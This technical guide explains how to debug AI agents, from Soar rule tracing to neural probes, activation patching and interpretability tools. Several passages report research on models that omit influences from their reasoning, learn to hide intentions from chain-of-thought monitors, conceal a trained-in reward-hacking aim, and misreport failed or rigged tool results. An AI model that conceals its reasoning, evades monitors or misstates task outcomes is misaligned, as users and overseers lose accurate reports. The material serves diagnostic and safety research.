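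"Why not" is harder to answer than "why" because there is no event to start from. AILog's *Whynot?*, part of the guide to a logical reasoning system, explains that a user can account for a conclusion by exploring the one proof that succeeded, but accounting for a missing conclusion requires exploring the whole search for a proof, including every rule that could have produced that conclusion. Either one of those rules failed when it should have succeeded, or nobody wrote the necessary rule. A tool can show where an existing rule failed, but only someone who knows what the agent should do can recognize that a rule is missing.

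### Where a learned rule came from

When reasoning in a substate produces a result for the state above, Soar can learn a rule that produces the same result in one step. To build the rule, Soar starts from the rule firing that created the result and follows the links backwards. It adds each condition that tested something in the state above to the new rule. When a condition tested an element that existed only in the substate, Soar leaves it out and continues to the firing that created that element.

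Soar's *explain* command lets a developer trace how an agent learned a rule. In the sample output, the learned rule moves the agent's gripper above a block. It has 14 conditions and two actions, and it summarizes five rule firings. One condition is that the gripper is holding nothing, and the output traces this condition to firing 30, in which a rule proposed the movement.

The developer can then open firing 30, which has nine conditions. Five tested the state above and became conditions of the learned rule. The other four tested elements that firings 27, 28 and 29 had created in the substate, and the developer can open those firings too. The command can show either the variables in the original rules or the values that matched, such as block B3.

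Recording is off by default, so the developer has to switch it on before the agent learns the rule. Soar's developers often record everything when debugging because it adds little overhead. Learning is also off by default. When it is off, Soar builds temporary rules, called justifications, to track what each result depends on. *Explain* can record these too, so it is useful even for an agent that doesn't learn.

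Complicated rules are easier to follow in a graph. Soar can draw the learned rule and every rule firing that contributed to it, with arrows from the actions of one rule to the conditions of the next. A second graph shows how Soar determined that variables in different rules referred to the same object. This helps when a learned rule wrongly requires two things to be identical, or wrongly allows them to differ.

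Such mistakes matter more now that Soar learns more general rules, because a mistake in any rule will affect many more problems. An arithmetic agent learned 1,263 rules in Soar 9.4 but only 8 in Soar 9.6, so a developer has far fewer to inspect. One of the older subtraction rules applied only if the top digit was 0 and the bottom digit was 7, while its newer counterpart applies whenever the top digit is smaller than the bottom one.

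### Tracing a wrong action to an overgeneral rule

A learned rule is overgeneral if it can apply in situations where the original reasoning would not have happened. One cause is a rule that checks that an element is missing from the substate. Soar cannot work out which conditions in the state above would make the element missing, so by default it leaves the test out of the learned rule.

Suppose a delivery robot can reach a laboratory by a corridor or by a longer route outside. It has no preference between them, so it reaches an impasse and creates a substate. In the substate, it checks the corridor for a closure notice and adds the mark "blocked" if it finds one. After the check, one rule makes the robot prefer the outside route if the mark is present, and another makes it prefer the corridor if the mark is absent.

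On Monday there is no notice, and the robot takes the corridor. Soar learns a rule that, in effect, prefers the corridor whenever both routes are available. On Tuesday there is a notice. The learned rule settles the choice immediately, so no impasse arises, the robot never makes the check, and it drives to a closed door. The developer can find the fault as follows:

1. Stop the agent before it chooses a route on Tuesday and run *preferences* with rule names. The preference for the corridor comes from a learned rule.
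2. Open that rule with *explain*. None of its conditions mentions a closure notice.
3. Look at how the rule was formed. The result came from the rule that prefers the corridor if the mark is absent, and the statistics confirm that the reasoning tested for an absence in the substate.
4. Delete the learned rule, switch off learning and repeat Tuesday's decision. The robot now checks the corridor and goes outside.

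The last step follows from Soar's definition of a correct learned rule. If Soar prevents the rule from firing, the agent's own reasoning should produce the same result. Here it produces a different one, so the rule is incorrect.

To repair the agent, the developer can make the original rule check the state above directly for the absence of the notice, a test that Soar can include in the rule it learns. The developer also has to delete the old learned rule. Soar has a setting that rejects every learned rule whose reasoning tested for an absence in the substate, but some agents use such tests so often that they would then learn nothing.

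Soar's dependency record also has gaps. If the robot recalls a fact from long-term memory, the record shows that the fact came from memory but not why Soar retrieved it rather than another. Soar might have chosen it because it was the most active memory at that moment, and might retrieve a different fact another day. A fact recalled directly into the substate counts as local, so a learned rule won't require it to be true.

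By default, Soar also ignores the rules that chose between operators within the substate, on the assumption that they affect only how quickly the agent finds a result. If they affect which result it finds, the learned rule may be overgeneral. A developer can change a setting to make Soar include these rules.

### Asking "why" about a recorded run

The commands described so far mostly require the developer to know which rule or element to ask about. Ko and Myers's Whyline, a debugger for Java programs, starts from the program's output instead. It records a run and lists "why did" and "why didn't" questions about what the program displayed, and the answers lead back to the responsible code.

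*Finding Causes of Program Output with the Java Whyline* (Ko and Myers, 2009) reports a controlled experiment in which developers with Whyline succeeded about three times as often as those with ordinary debugging tools, and worked about twice as fast. This is stronger evidence than most agent debuggers have, because it measures success at finding faults. But Whyline keeps its detailed trace in memory, so it is unsuitable for runs of more than a few minutes or programs that process a lot of data.

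*The "Why did you do that?" Button* (Koeman, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) applies the idea to agents with beliefs, goals and intentions (plans in progress). Its prototype works with the agent language Gwendolen. It extends the GOAL debugger's method of recording state changes to include events such as creating an intention and selecting a plan.

To explain an action, the program searches backwards for the most recent time the agent selected a plan containing that action. To explain the plan, it looks for the event that triggered the plan and the beliefs that made it applicable. It then traces each belief or goal back through any earlier plans until it reaches something the agent perceived or the agent's initial state.

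Gwendolen agents can switch between several intentions, so the most recent plan in the trace may be unrelated to the action. The recorder therefore gives each intention a number, and the search considers only events with the same number as the action. Winikoff's earlier system for AgentSpeak, another agent language, assumed that an agent finished one plan before doing anything else.

The full chain of reasons could go back to the start of the run, so the prototype initially gives only the reasons for selecting the plan and creating the intention. In one example, a user asks why a robot lifted some rubble and can then click to ask why it believed it was at position (5, 5). For each application, the programmer writes a dictionary that translates the program's symbols into ordinary language. A wrong entry would make a correct explanation read as false.

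Koeman and colleagues did not formally evaluate the prototype, but they showed some of its explanations to the developers of an agent that guides an uncrewed aircraft around oil rigs. The developers thought their users would find the explanations helpful. The prototype doesn't answer "why not" questions. To do so, it would also need to check steps that never ran because an earlier step in the same plan failed.

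### What a language model writes about its reasons

A language-model agent's dependency record is exact only down to the model call. The control code can store the prompt, and the reply can depend only on the prompt, the model's weights and settings, and any randomness in generating it. But the prompt may contain thousands of words, and the record doesn't show which of them affected the reply.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text is easy to read, and it can affect the answer because the model processes it while producing the rest of the reply. However, the text may leave out some influences, and the answer may not follow from it. An explanation the model gives only when asked later is even weaker evidence, because it can't have influenced a decision the model had already made.

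Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) measured such omissions in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor favoured one answer. If a model changed its answer to match the hint, the hint had probably influenced it. The researchers then checked whether the reasoning mentioned the hint, and adjusted for answer changes that would have happened by chance.

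On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. Reasoning that omitted the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

In another experiment, the researchers trained a model in six settings where a hint pointed to a wrong answer that earned a reward. The model learned to choose the wrong answer on more than 99% of prompts. In five of the six settings, its reasoning mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time, so a developer who searched the reasoning for the cause of the wrong answers would almost never have found it there.

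Omissions can also occur without a planted hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak et al., 2025) asked models pairs of questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" Some models systematically answered yes to both or no to both, and wrote a coherent argument each time. The paper interprets these arguments as rationalizations of a bias towards one answer. It found this pattern in 13% of pairs for GPT-4o-mini, but in only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length.

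Claude 3.7 Sonnet did badly on one test and very well on the other. A single "faithfulness rate" for a model would therefore be misleading, since the rate depends on the type of influence and how researchers detect it. All these models are well over a year old, and current models may behave differently.

### When a task needs written reasoning

A model can follow a hint such as "the professor thinks it's C" without any intermediate steps, so it doesn't need to write about the hint. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* that this limits what the hint experiments show. They distinguish reasoning text that rationalizes an answer from text in which the model works out the answer.

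Researchers repeated earlier experiments with hints that were harder to use, so that the models had to work through several steps to benefit from them. The models then showed those steps in their reasoning. The researchers also tested whether models could hide their intentions from a monitor that read the reasoning. The models could learn to do this only with substantial help, such as detailed strategies written by people or repeated optimization against the monitor.

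This reply seems good for tasks that a model can't do without written steps. If an agent miscalculates a budget over twenty lines of reasoning, the line with the mistake is a sensible place to start looking. The reply is less reassuring about quick choices, such as which of two tools to call or which search result to open. Agents make many of these choices, and a model can make them without writing down what influenced it. The reply will also apply to fewer tasks as models become able to do more without written steps.

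### Testing a stated reason

A developer should use an agent's stated reasoning to form a hypothesis, then test it with an intervention. Suppose a coding agent deletes a file, and its stated reason is that a search found no other code using the file. The developer can return to the recorded step before the decision, change the search result to list another program that uses the file, and let the agent continue.

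This takes several runs of each version. If the agent deletes the file in 18 of 20 runs with the original search result and 3 of 20 with the changed one, the result clearly matters. If it deletes the file in 18 runs with the original and 17 with the changed one, the stated reason probably had little to do with the decision, though with only 20 runs of each, the true difference could still be as much as 25 percentage points.

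The developer should also test influences that the reasoning doesn't mention. For example, the agent's memory might contain a note that the user dislikes old code. Removing the note also shortens the prompt, which may itself change the reply, so it is better to replace the note with an irrelevant one of similar length. If the agent's deletions then stop, the note influenced the decision even though the agent never mentioned it.

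A developer can also edit the agent's reasoning. If the developer changes "no other code uses this file" to "two programs use this file" and the agent still deletes the file, the decision doesn't depend much on that sentence. The prompt may have influenced the decision directly, and intervening on the model's activations can help trace the influence back to the prompt.

To test whether a cause in a dependency record was necessary, a developer has to remove it and rerun the agent. If two Soar rules independently create preferences for the same operator, deleting only one may leave the choice unchanged. The developer would have to delete both to see the agent choose differently.

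## Probing the representations inside a neural module

A dependency record doesn't show how a neural network gets from its input to its output, because the intermediate states are long lists of numbers. In a few architectures, researchers decided what each group of neurons would represent before they built the network. Most networks learn their own representations during training, and a developer has to work out what they mean.

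### Networks built to be decoded

*A Large-Scale Model of the Functioning Brain* (Eliasmith, 2012) presents Spaun, a brain model with 2.5 million simulated neurons. Spaun takes images of characters as input and responds by drawing with a simulated arm. It performs eight tasks, including copying a digit, counting and recalling a list. It runs in Nengo, a simulator that builds networks of neurons using the Neural Engineering Framework. *BioSpaun* (2016) likens this method to a compiler because the researcher specifies a computation and an optimization procedure finds a way for spiking neurons to carry it out.

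Suppose a group of neurons has to represent a list of numbers x. Neuron j responds with

aⱼ(x) = Gⱼ(αⱼ eⱼ·x + Jⱼ)

where eⱼ is the direction that excites the neuron most, αⱼ is its sensitivity, Jⱼ is a constant background input and Gⱼ is its response curve. A tool recovers an estimate of x by adding up the responses, each multiplied by a decoder dⱼ:

x̂ = Σⱼ dⱼ aⱼ(x)

Two idealized neurons show how this works for a single number. The first responds with x when x is positive and is otherwise silent, and the second responds with −x when x is negative. If x is −0.6, their responses are 0 and 0.6. Decoders of 1 and −1 recover −0.6, while decoders of 1 and 1 give its absolute value, 0.6. The same activity can therefore yield several quantities, and Nengo computes decoders for each one the researcher requests. *A Spiking Neural Model of the Mental Lexicon* (2026) explains that these decoders are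 calculated from a sample of possible values, so they may be less accurate for values unlike those sampled.

In Spaun, the decoded lists of numbers stand for concepts. To remember that the third digit in a list was a 2, the model combines its pattern for TWO with its pattern for the third position and adds the result to working memory. Suppose Spaun sees 4, 2, 7 and draws 4, 2, 1. A developer can decode working memory, extract the item in third position and compare it with the pattern for each digit. If it is closest to SEVEN, the fault is probably in recall or in the control of the arm. If it is closest to ONE, vision is the first thing to check. Eliasmith added this comparison to help people read the plots, and Spaun never makes it.

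### Fitting a linear probe

Researchers began studying the representations that neural networks learn long before language models. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace this work to Hinton, who in 1986 studied concepts spread over many units, and Elman, who in 1991 followed a small network's internal state as it read a sentence word by word. Probes became popular in the second half of the 2010s, when researchers used them to catalogue the grammatical information in language networks.

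Suppose a language-model agent tries to save a report, the tool returns an error, and the agent tells the user that the report is saved. The developer wants to know whether the network registered the error. A linear probe can help to answer this:

1. Collect recorded steps in which a tool call failed and others in which it succeeded. Take the labels from the tool's own status codes, not from what the agent wrote.
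2. Run each prompt through the network and save the activations h at one layer and one position, such as the last token before the reply.
3. Fit a list of weights w and a number b so that p = sigmoid(w·h + b) is close to 1 for failures and close to 0 for successes. The sigmoid of z is 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), so if w·h + b is 2, the probe gives an 88% probability of failure.
4. Repeat this for other layers and positions, and choose the best on examples that the fitting did not use.
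5. Test the chosen probe on new situations, such as tools that were absent from the earlier data.

The last step matters because the probe may have learned to detect the word "error". The test should include successes that contain the word, such as "0 errors found", and failures that don't, such as "disk full". Probes for whether a statement is true have failed in this way. According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), some stopped working on negated sentences, which suggests they had detected something that only correlated with truth in the training data. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) reports that the performance of probes for language learners' proficiency dropped by 37.9% on data from a different source. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) found that probes performed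 poorly on long contexts and conversations with many turns, and an agent's prompts usually have both.

A probe can fail even when the information is present. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) used probes to predict, before a model answered, whether it would be right. When GPT-OSS-20B reasoned at length, a linear probe scored 0.64 and a small neural network scored 0.76. The score is the chance that the probe ranks a random question the model got right above a random one it got wrong, so guessing would score 0.5. Some of the information was present in a form that no single weighted sum could extract.

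### Control tasks

A more powerful probe brings a different problem, because it may learn the task itself instead of showing what the network has learned. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed measuring this by giving every word in the vocabulary a random label and training the probe to predict those labels. The network can't have learned the random labels, so the probe can succeed only by recognizing each word and memorizing its label.

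For the agent, the developer could flip a coin for each of 300 commands and label each step with the result for its command. The same commands must appear in the training and test data, or memorizing the labels would not help on the test data. Suppose a probe is 92% accurate on real failures and 88% accurate on the coin flips. The 92% shows little, because the probe could have achieved most of it by memorizing which commands usually fail. A probe that scores 90% on real failures and 60% on coin flips is much better evidence, despite its lower accuracy on failures.

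Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on random labels. When they probed a language network for parts of speech, a linear probe and a small neural network scored almost the same on the real task, 97.2% and 97.3%. On random labels they scored 71.2% and 92.8%, so their selectivities were 26.0 and 4.5 points. Shrinking the neural probe's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered its accuracy on the real task by only 0.1 points.

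Control tasks have critics. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that the best solution to a control task is memorization, whereas a real task can require more, since a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb but always has the same label in the control task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random labels fell sharply when the probed network was untrained, so this accuracy depends on how easily a probe can identify words from the activations as well as on the probe's power. Selectivity is therefore safest for comparing probes on the same layer of the same network.

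### Information the network doesn't use

Even a selective probe with good results on new tools would show only that the activations contain the information. The network may carry the tool's error message forward without using it in any later computation. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied networks that count objects in images and found that probes could read the count from the parts of the final layer's state that corresponded to the objects, but replacing those parts did not affect the answer. In the middle layers, replacing them changed the answer although probes could read little from them. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar gap in the language model Qwen3 14B, where relations such as which category a concept belongs to were often readable but only weakly controlled the model's predictions.

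To test whether an agent uses what a probe reads, the developer can subtract the part of h that lies along the probe's direction w and check whether the agent behaves differently. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows why this test can mislead in two ways. Suppose a network stores two copies of a fact y, so that h = (y, y), and the probe reads the first. After the subtraction, h is (0, y). The old probe fails, but a new one can read y from the second copy. If the network uses the second copy, its behaviour won't change, and the developer will wrongly conclude that it didn't need the fact. If it uses the first, its behaviour will change even though h still contains the fact.

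In one network that tracked how deeply brackets were nested, Jiang found that removing the probe's direction reduced the network's accuracy by nearly a third, yet a newly fitted probe was still perfectly accurate. A better test removes one direction after another until no linear probe beats chance, then compares the loss in accuracy with the loss from removing the same number of random directions. In two pretrained models, removing the probes' directions reduced accuracy by 71% and 89% in relative terms, compared with less than 3% for random directions. The test still can't remove information stored in a nonlinear form.

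### Activation patching

Activation patching copies a network's activations from one run into another, so the developer doesn't need to know which direction holds the information. It takes three runs:

1. In the clean run, the network receives the real prompt, in which the tool reports that the disk is full. Save the activations.
2. In the corrupted run, it receives the same prompt except that the tool reports success. The two reports should have the same number of tokens so that positions correspond.
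3. In the patched run, give it the corrupted prompt again, but at one layer and position replace its activations with those from the clean run. Let the network compute the rest as usual.

The developer also needs a measure of behaviour. Suppose it is the network's raw score for "retry" minus its raw score for "done". In a case where the agent responds correctly, this might be 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 2.5 in the patched run. The effect of the patch is then

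(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (2.5 − (−2)) / (4 − (−2)) = 4.5 / 6 = 0.75

Copying these activations restored three quarters of the difference between the two runs, which shows that they carry information that affects the choice. The measure also rose above zero, so retrying is now the network's more likely choice.

A score of 0.75 doesn't mean that 75% of the information is stored at that point. The next layer might also score 0.75, because the same information passes through both, and the scores would then add up to 1.5. The score also doesn't mean that the activations are necessary, since the network may have another route to the same choice. The developer can test this by patching in the other direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one. The score also depends on the measure. If "retry" and "done" are the only options, the probability of "retry" is 98% in the clean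 run, 12% in the corrupted run and 92% in the patched run, so the same patch scores 0.93 when measured by probability.

The developer also can't tell from the score what the activations represent. The activations from the clean run contain everything that differs between the prompts, which may include the word "disk" as well as the fact that something failed. The developer can repeat the test with other errors and other successful results to see which differences matter.

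A high patching score doesn't necessarily indicate the best place for a repair. *Behemoth* (2026) compared patching with two ways of changing what a network knows. For one part of the network, patching pointed to the first block at the position of a sentence's subject, which was also the best place for a targeted edit of the weights. But when the network was partly retrained instead, retraining the last blocks best preserved its accuracy, and the patching results gave little indication of this.

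Patching is still the strongest test so far for the agent that claimed to have saved the report. If a probe can detect the failure but patching has no effect at any layer, the network is not using the tool's report of the failure. If patching pushes the output strongly toward "retry" but the agent still says "done", something else in the prompt may be pushing more strongly toward "done".

### Sparse features

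Probes find only the properties a developer thinks to look for. Sparse autoencoders produce a list of candidates without labelled examples. They start from the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so each neuron takes part in many of them. The steps are:

1. Collect activations from a large amount of text.
2. Train an autoencoder to rebuild each h as a constant plus Σⱼ zⱼdⱼ, where each dⱼ is a learned direction, called a feature, and zⱼ is how strongly it is present. There may be tens of thousands of features, and training penalizes the use of many at once.
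3. Name each feature by looking at the texts in which it is strongest. A language model usually does this.
4. Change a feature's strength and check that the network's behaviour changes as the name predicts.

By 2024 researchers had extracted features from large commercial models, but more recent evidence of their usefulness is mixed. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a test in which AI agents investigated a model with a hidden aim. Its developers had trained it on documents about the supposed biases of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, and then taught it to exploit those biases and conceal this. In earlier work, agents given features from a sparse autoencoder could discover the aim, but only if the autoencoder had been trained on the same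 documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found no reliable benefit from features learned from general text. The agents could find a feature for chocolate in recipes, one of the model's odd preferences, but no feature for the idea connecting those preferences.

The autoencoder has a serious limit as a debugging tool, because an unusual failure may involve a concept it never learned. Barez and colleagues list other problems, including features that never activate, duplicate features, and features that change between training runs.

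A feature may also have a convincing name but little influence on the model's output. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested whether copying five features from one sentence to another would change the verb form preferred by GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. The preference never changed in 512 test prompts with a standard set of features, and changed 9% of the time with the best alternative set. One possible reason is that the features are trained to reconstruct the model's activations, and activations can be close to the intended ones without producing the intended behaviour, as *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) found.

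### Attribution graphs

Unlike a list of features, an attribution graph shows how one feature leads to another in a single reply. Researchers first train a replacement model, which imitates parts of the original network using sparse features. They then run it on the prompt and calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output. If a feature has strength 3 and its connection to another has weight 0.5, it contributes 1.5 to that feature. After removing the weak connections, they group and name the remaining features. Finally, they change some of these features and check the effect on the original network.

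Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, recount a 2025 experiment in which researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. An attribution graph showed a feature for Texas becoming active before the answer, Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas feature with one for California, the model answered Sacramento. This test could have refuted the graph, so its result is much better evidence than the graph alone.

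Fraser-Taliente and colleagues (2026) describe a case closer to that of the agent with the unsaved report. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 to do a simple calculation using a code tool, which they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. An attribution graph showed that an "ends in 92" feature at the tool's result had some influence on the answer, but less than an "ends in 91" feature that the model had computed while reading the question. A probe that detected 492 in the activations would not have shown that the earlier result had more influence.

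The main weakness is that a graph describes the replacement model, which may produce the same outputs as the original but compute them differently. Testing the graph's predictions on the original reduces this risk, but the features that the researchers change still belong to the replacement. Šekrst and Geld also note that each prompt requires a lot of human work, so a developer can't draw a graph for every step of a long run.

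### Putting activations into words

Two newer methods train a language model to describe activations in ordinary language. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer questions about another model's activations. An oracle's prompt contains a question and placeholder tokens. At each placeholder, the software adds a saved activation, scaled to match the oracle's own, and the oracle writes an answer. The oracle learns from about a million examples with known answers, such as whether a review is positive or which words come next.

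In one test, the researchers used models that others had trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that read activations. Oracles matched or beat every other method on three of four such tasks.

The oracle is itself a capable language model, which causes its best-known problem. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle may reconstruct the original text from the activations and answer from that text. If a developer asks whether the save failed, the oracle could recover the words "disk full" and infer the failure itself, even if the agent's network never did. Simply rephrasing a question can also change an oracle's scores, by up to 10% in those that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built.

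Natural language autoencoders describe a network's activations in text without needing a question. One copy of the network, the verbalizer, turns an activation into a few short paragraphs. Another copy, the reconstructor, tries to recreate the activation from this text alone. Both first learn from summaries that another model wrote, then train together to make the recreated activation as close as possible to the original. For three Claude models, the autoencoders recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations, where always guessing the average would recover none.

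The best evidence that these descriptions help with debugging comes from an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions referred to the other language long before the model used it, which suggested that the model had misidentified the user as a native speaker of that language. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training examples, and they found some in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in the original language. They could confirm this fault without relying on the descriptions.

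Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, studied cases in which Qwen3-8B, a small model acting as an agent with broken tools, made up a result and didn't admit it. Some descriptions of its activations contained phrases such as "mock license records", which suggest that the model represented the result as false. However, scores on this test varied so much between training runs that the researchers didn't use it to compare versions of the method.

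The descriptions also contain invented details. For a text about Korean history, one description named a source the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for themes, and trust a claim more if it recurs at several nearby tokens. They found that the rate of false claims stayed about the same during training, whereas *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) found that unsupported details increased. The two studies used different models, which may explain the disagreement. Bazzani and Mossing reduced false claims with a short final stage of training that rewarded accuracy. They also found that longer training made the descriptions worse at revealing some kinds of information, even as reconstruction kept improving.

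Šekrst and Geld make the more basic objection that a text can identify an activation well enough to reconstruct it while wrongly describing what the activation does. Editing the description and feeding the resulting activation back into the network provides some evidence about what the activation does. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and made related edits in the description of an activation from a half-finished rhyme, the model ended the line with the new rhyme about half the time. This shows that the activation influences the rhyme, but Šekrst and Geld argue that such edits don't establish whether the activation is a plan, a belief or something else.

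In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether interpretability tools help predict a model's ordinary behaviour. They gave an AI agent a transcript and asked whether a particular edit to the prompt would change what the model did. The agent predicted no better with activation oracles, natural language autoencoders or sparse features than with the transcript alone. The tools' outputs usually included both the edited detail and the behaviour, but the autoencoder's descriptions explicitly connected them in only 0.6% of the cases where the edit mattered. The agent could read activations but not change them, so the result isn't evidence against patching.

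These methods had done well at finding hidden aims and secret words that researchers had trained into a model, but a fault in a working agent is usually more like the ordinary behaviour in the later study. A developer should therefore treat a description as a suggestion of what to test.

### What access the tools need

All of these methods require access to the network's activations, and some also require its weights.

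| Method | Access | What someone has to train |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Read activations | A small model, on labelled examples |
| Activation patching | Read and replace activations | Nothing |
| Sparse features | Read activations, and replace them to test a feature | An autoencoder for each layer studied |
| Attribution graph | Weights and all activations | A replacement model |
| Activation oracle or natural language autoencoder | Read activations, and usually copy the weights | One or two language models |
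| Prompt edits | Send prompts and read replies | Nothing |

With an open-weight model, the developer attaches a hook, a function that the software calls whenever a chosen layer finishes. The hook can save the layer's output or replace it. Jiang warns that software may label different quantities as the output of a layer. In one family of models, the network has rescaled the last entry in the saved list of layer outputs, so a developer who reads from this list and writes to the layer itself would be comparing different quantities without getting an error message.

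Saving every activation is rarely practical. Qwen3-8B has 36 layers and 4,096 activations per token in each, so a prompt of 10,000 tokens produces about 3 gigabytes at two bytes per number. It is usually better to save the exact tokens and recompute the activations later. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports that for Llama and Qwen models at 32-bit precision, the activations for a prompt were identical regardless of how many requests the computer processed at once. At lower precision they may differ slightly, so the developer should check that a probe gives the same answers under the original conditions and those used to recompute the activations.

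Developers who train their own network can also record data during training. *iNNspector* (Spinner, Fürst and El-Assady, 2024) describes a system that logs this data and displays it at every level, from several models side by side to a single neuron. The system suits a small vision or control module inside a larger architecture.

Shared services reduce the computing and programming that probing requires. NNsight is a Python library for reading and changing activations, and it can run the developer's code on remote servers that host large open models. Neuronpedia is a website for exploring features and other results without writing code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released natural language autoencoders for several open models there, along with their training code. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues trained an oracle for the smallest model in their study in only about 10 hours on one high-end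 graphics processor.

If the agent uses a closed model on another company's servers, the developer usually can't read any activations. Running the same prompt through an open model may suggest an explanation, but the closed model may work differently. The developer can still use these methods on other neural modules in the agent, such as a vision network or the model that searches its memory.

Prompt edits can also identify causes quite precisely. In one case that Karvonen, Ong and colleagues investigated, the model Gemma 3 27B misdescribed a function called randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 replies, it gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, although the code returns values from 2 to 11. With the parameters renamed a and b, it made this mistake in only 1 of 30 replies, so the original names had caused the mistake. An AI agent carried out the investigation, and a typical investigation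 cost $1 to $2. The edit shows which part of the prompt caused the mistake but not where in the network it arose. Knowing which part of the prompt is responsible may be enough for a developer who can change only the prompt.

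## Locating the module or step that caused a failure

Probes and prompt edits examine one model call at a time, but a run may contain dozens of calls, and the fault may be in the memory or the control code instead. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that a language-model agent can also fail silently, where an ordinary program would stop with an error. A developer can narrow the search in five stages:

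1. Reproduce the failure. Run the agent repeatedly from the same starting point and count how often it fails.
2. Test each module against its interface, using inputs from the failed runs.
3. Replace suspect modules, one at a time, with substitutes that work correctly, and see whether the agent succeeds more often.
4. Search the trace of a failed run for the step where it went wrong.
5. Repair the fault, then rerun the failed tasks along with some that used to succeed.

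### Automated tests for modules

Koeman and colleagues built a tool that tests agent programs written in languages such as GOAL. It tests modules, which in GOAL are groups of rules. The researchers considered single rules too small to be the unit of testing, because the tests would then be longer than the program.

A programmer can attach three kinds of condition to a module. A precondition must hold when the agent enters the module, a postcondition must hold when it leaves, and an in-condition applies in between. In-conditions use two operators. "Never X" fails as soon as X is true, and "X leads to Y" fails if the module ends and Y has not followed every occurrence of X. For a robot that delivers blocks, the conditions might be that it never heads for another room while holding a block it should deliver, and that perceiving a new location leads to a matching belief. When a condition fails,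 the tool stops the run and shows the last instruction the agent executed.

Koeman and colleagues recommend first testing whether the agent updates its beliefs correctly, because the other test conditions depend on those beliefs. For example, the condition that a robot never puts down a block outside a room could fail just because the robot's belief about its location is out of date.

The tool's automated tests detected 88% of the 82 failures that Michael Winikoff had already found by hand in 20 programs, and 20 more. The failures they missed occurred only when someone paused an agent while its environment kept running. The robot could then receive two updates in the same cycle, one for leaving a room and one for entering another, which never happens at normal speed.

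The tool stopped at the faulty code for 63 of the 82 failures that the tests detected (77%), but it hardly ever did so when the agent had failed to choose the right action. This may be because a test of the form "X leads to Y" can't fail until the module ends, and by then the agent may have run a lot of unrelated code. The same researchers later reported that the faults behind wrong actions also tend to lie far back in a run.

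In a second sample of 10 programs, only 13 of 53 failures (25%) led directly to the faulty code. For this sample, Koeman and colleagues had started from requirements for the agent's overall behaviour, whereas for the first they had written conditions for every percept, action and goal. They don't claim to know why the percentage fell, but a condition on one small update would plausibly fail closer to the fault than a condition on the whole task.

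Developers can also set similar conditions for the modules of a language-model agent. For a memory that stores customer records, a developer could require that every request names a customer, that the record returned belongs to that customer, and that the memory never returns a deleted record. If a request doesn't name a customer and the answer is wrong, the developer should look for the fault in the module that sent the request, not in the memory.

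### Replacing one module at a time

A module can pass all its tests and still cause failures if the tests don't cover what matters. Replacing the module with a perfect substitute shows how much its mistakes reduce the whole agent's performance. In a simulation, a substitute for perception can read the true positions of objects from the simulator. For memory, the developer can prepare the correct record for each request, and for planning, a person may have to write the plans.

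Consider an invented agent with four modules that succeeds in 40 of 100 runs. The developer replaces each module in turn and runs the agent 100 times with each substitute. The standard error of the difference between two success rates p₁ and p₂, each from n runs, is

SE = √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

For memory, the standard error of the difference is √(0.4 × 0.6/100 + 0.78 × 0.22/100) = 0.064, or 6.4 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed difference.

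| Module replaced | Success rate | Change in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | | |
| Perception | 45% | +5 | −9 to +19 |
| Memory | 78% | +38 | +25 to +51 |
| Planning | 52% | +12 | −2 to +26 |
| Action | 41% | +1 | −13 to +15 |

Only the change for memory is clearly different from zero. If no substitute made any difference, the chance that at least one of the four intervals would wrongly exclude zero is up to 20%. Using wider intervals of 2.5 standard errors reduces this to about 5%. The interval for memory is then 22 to 54 points, which still excludes zero.

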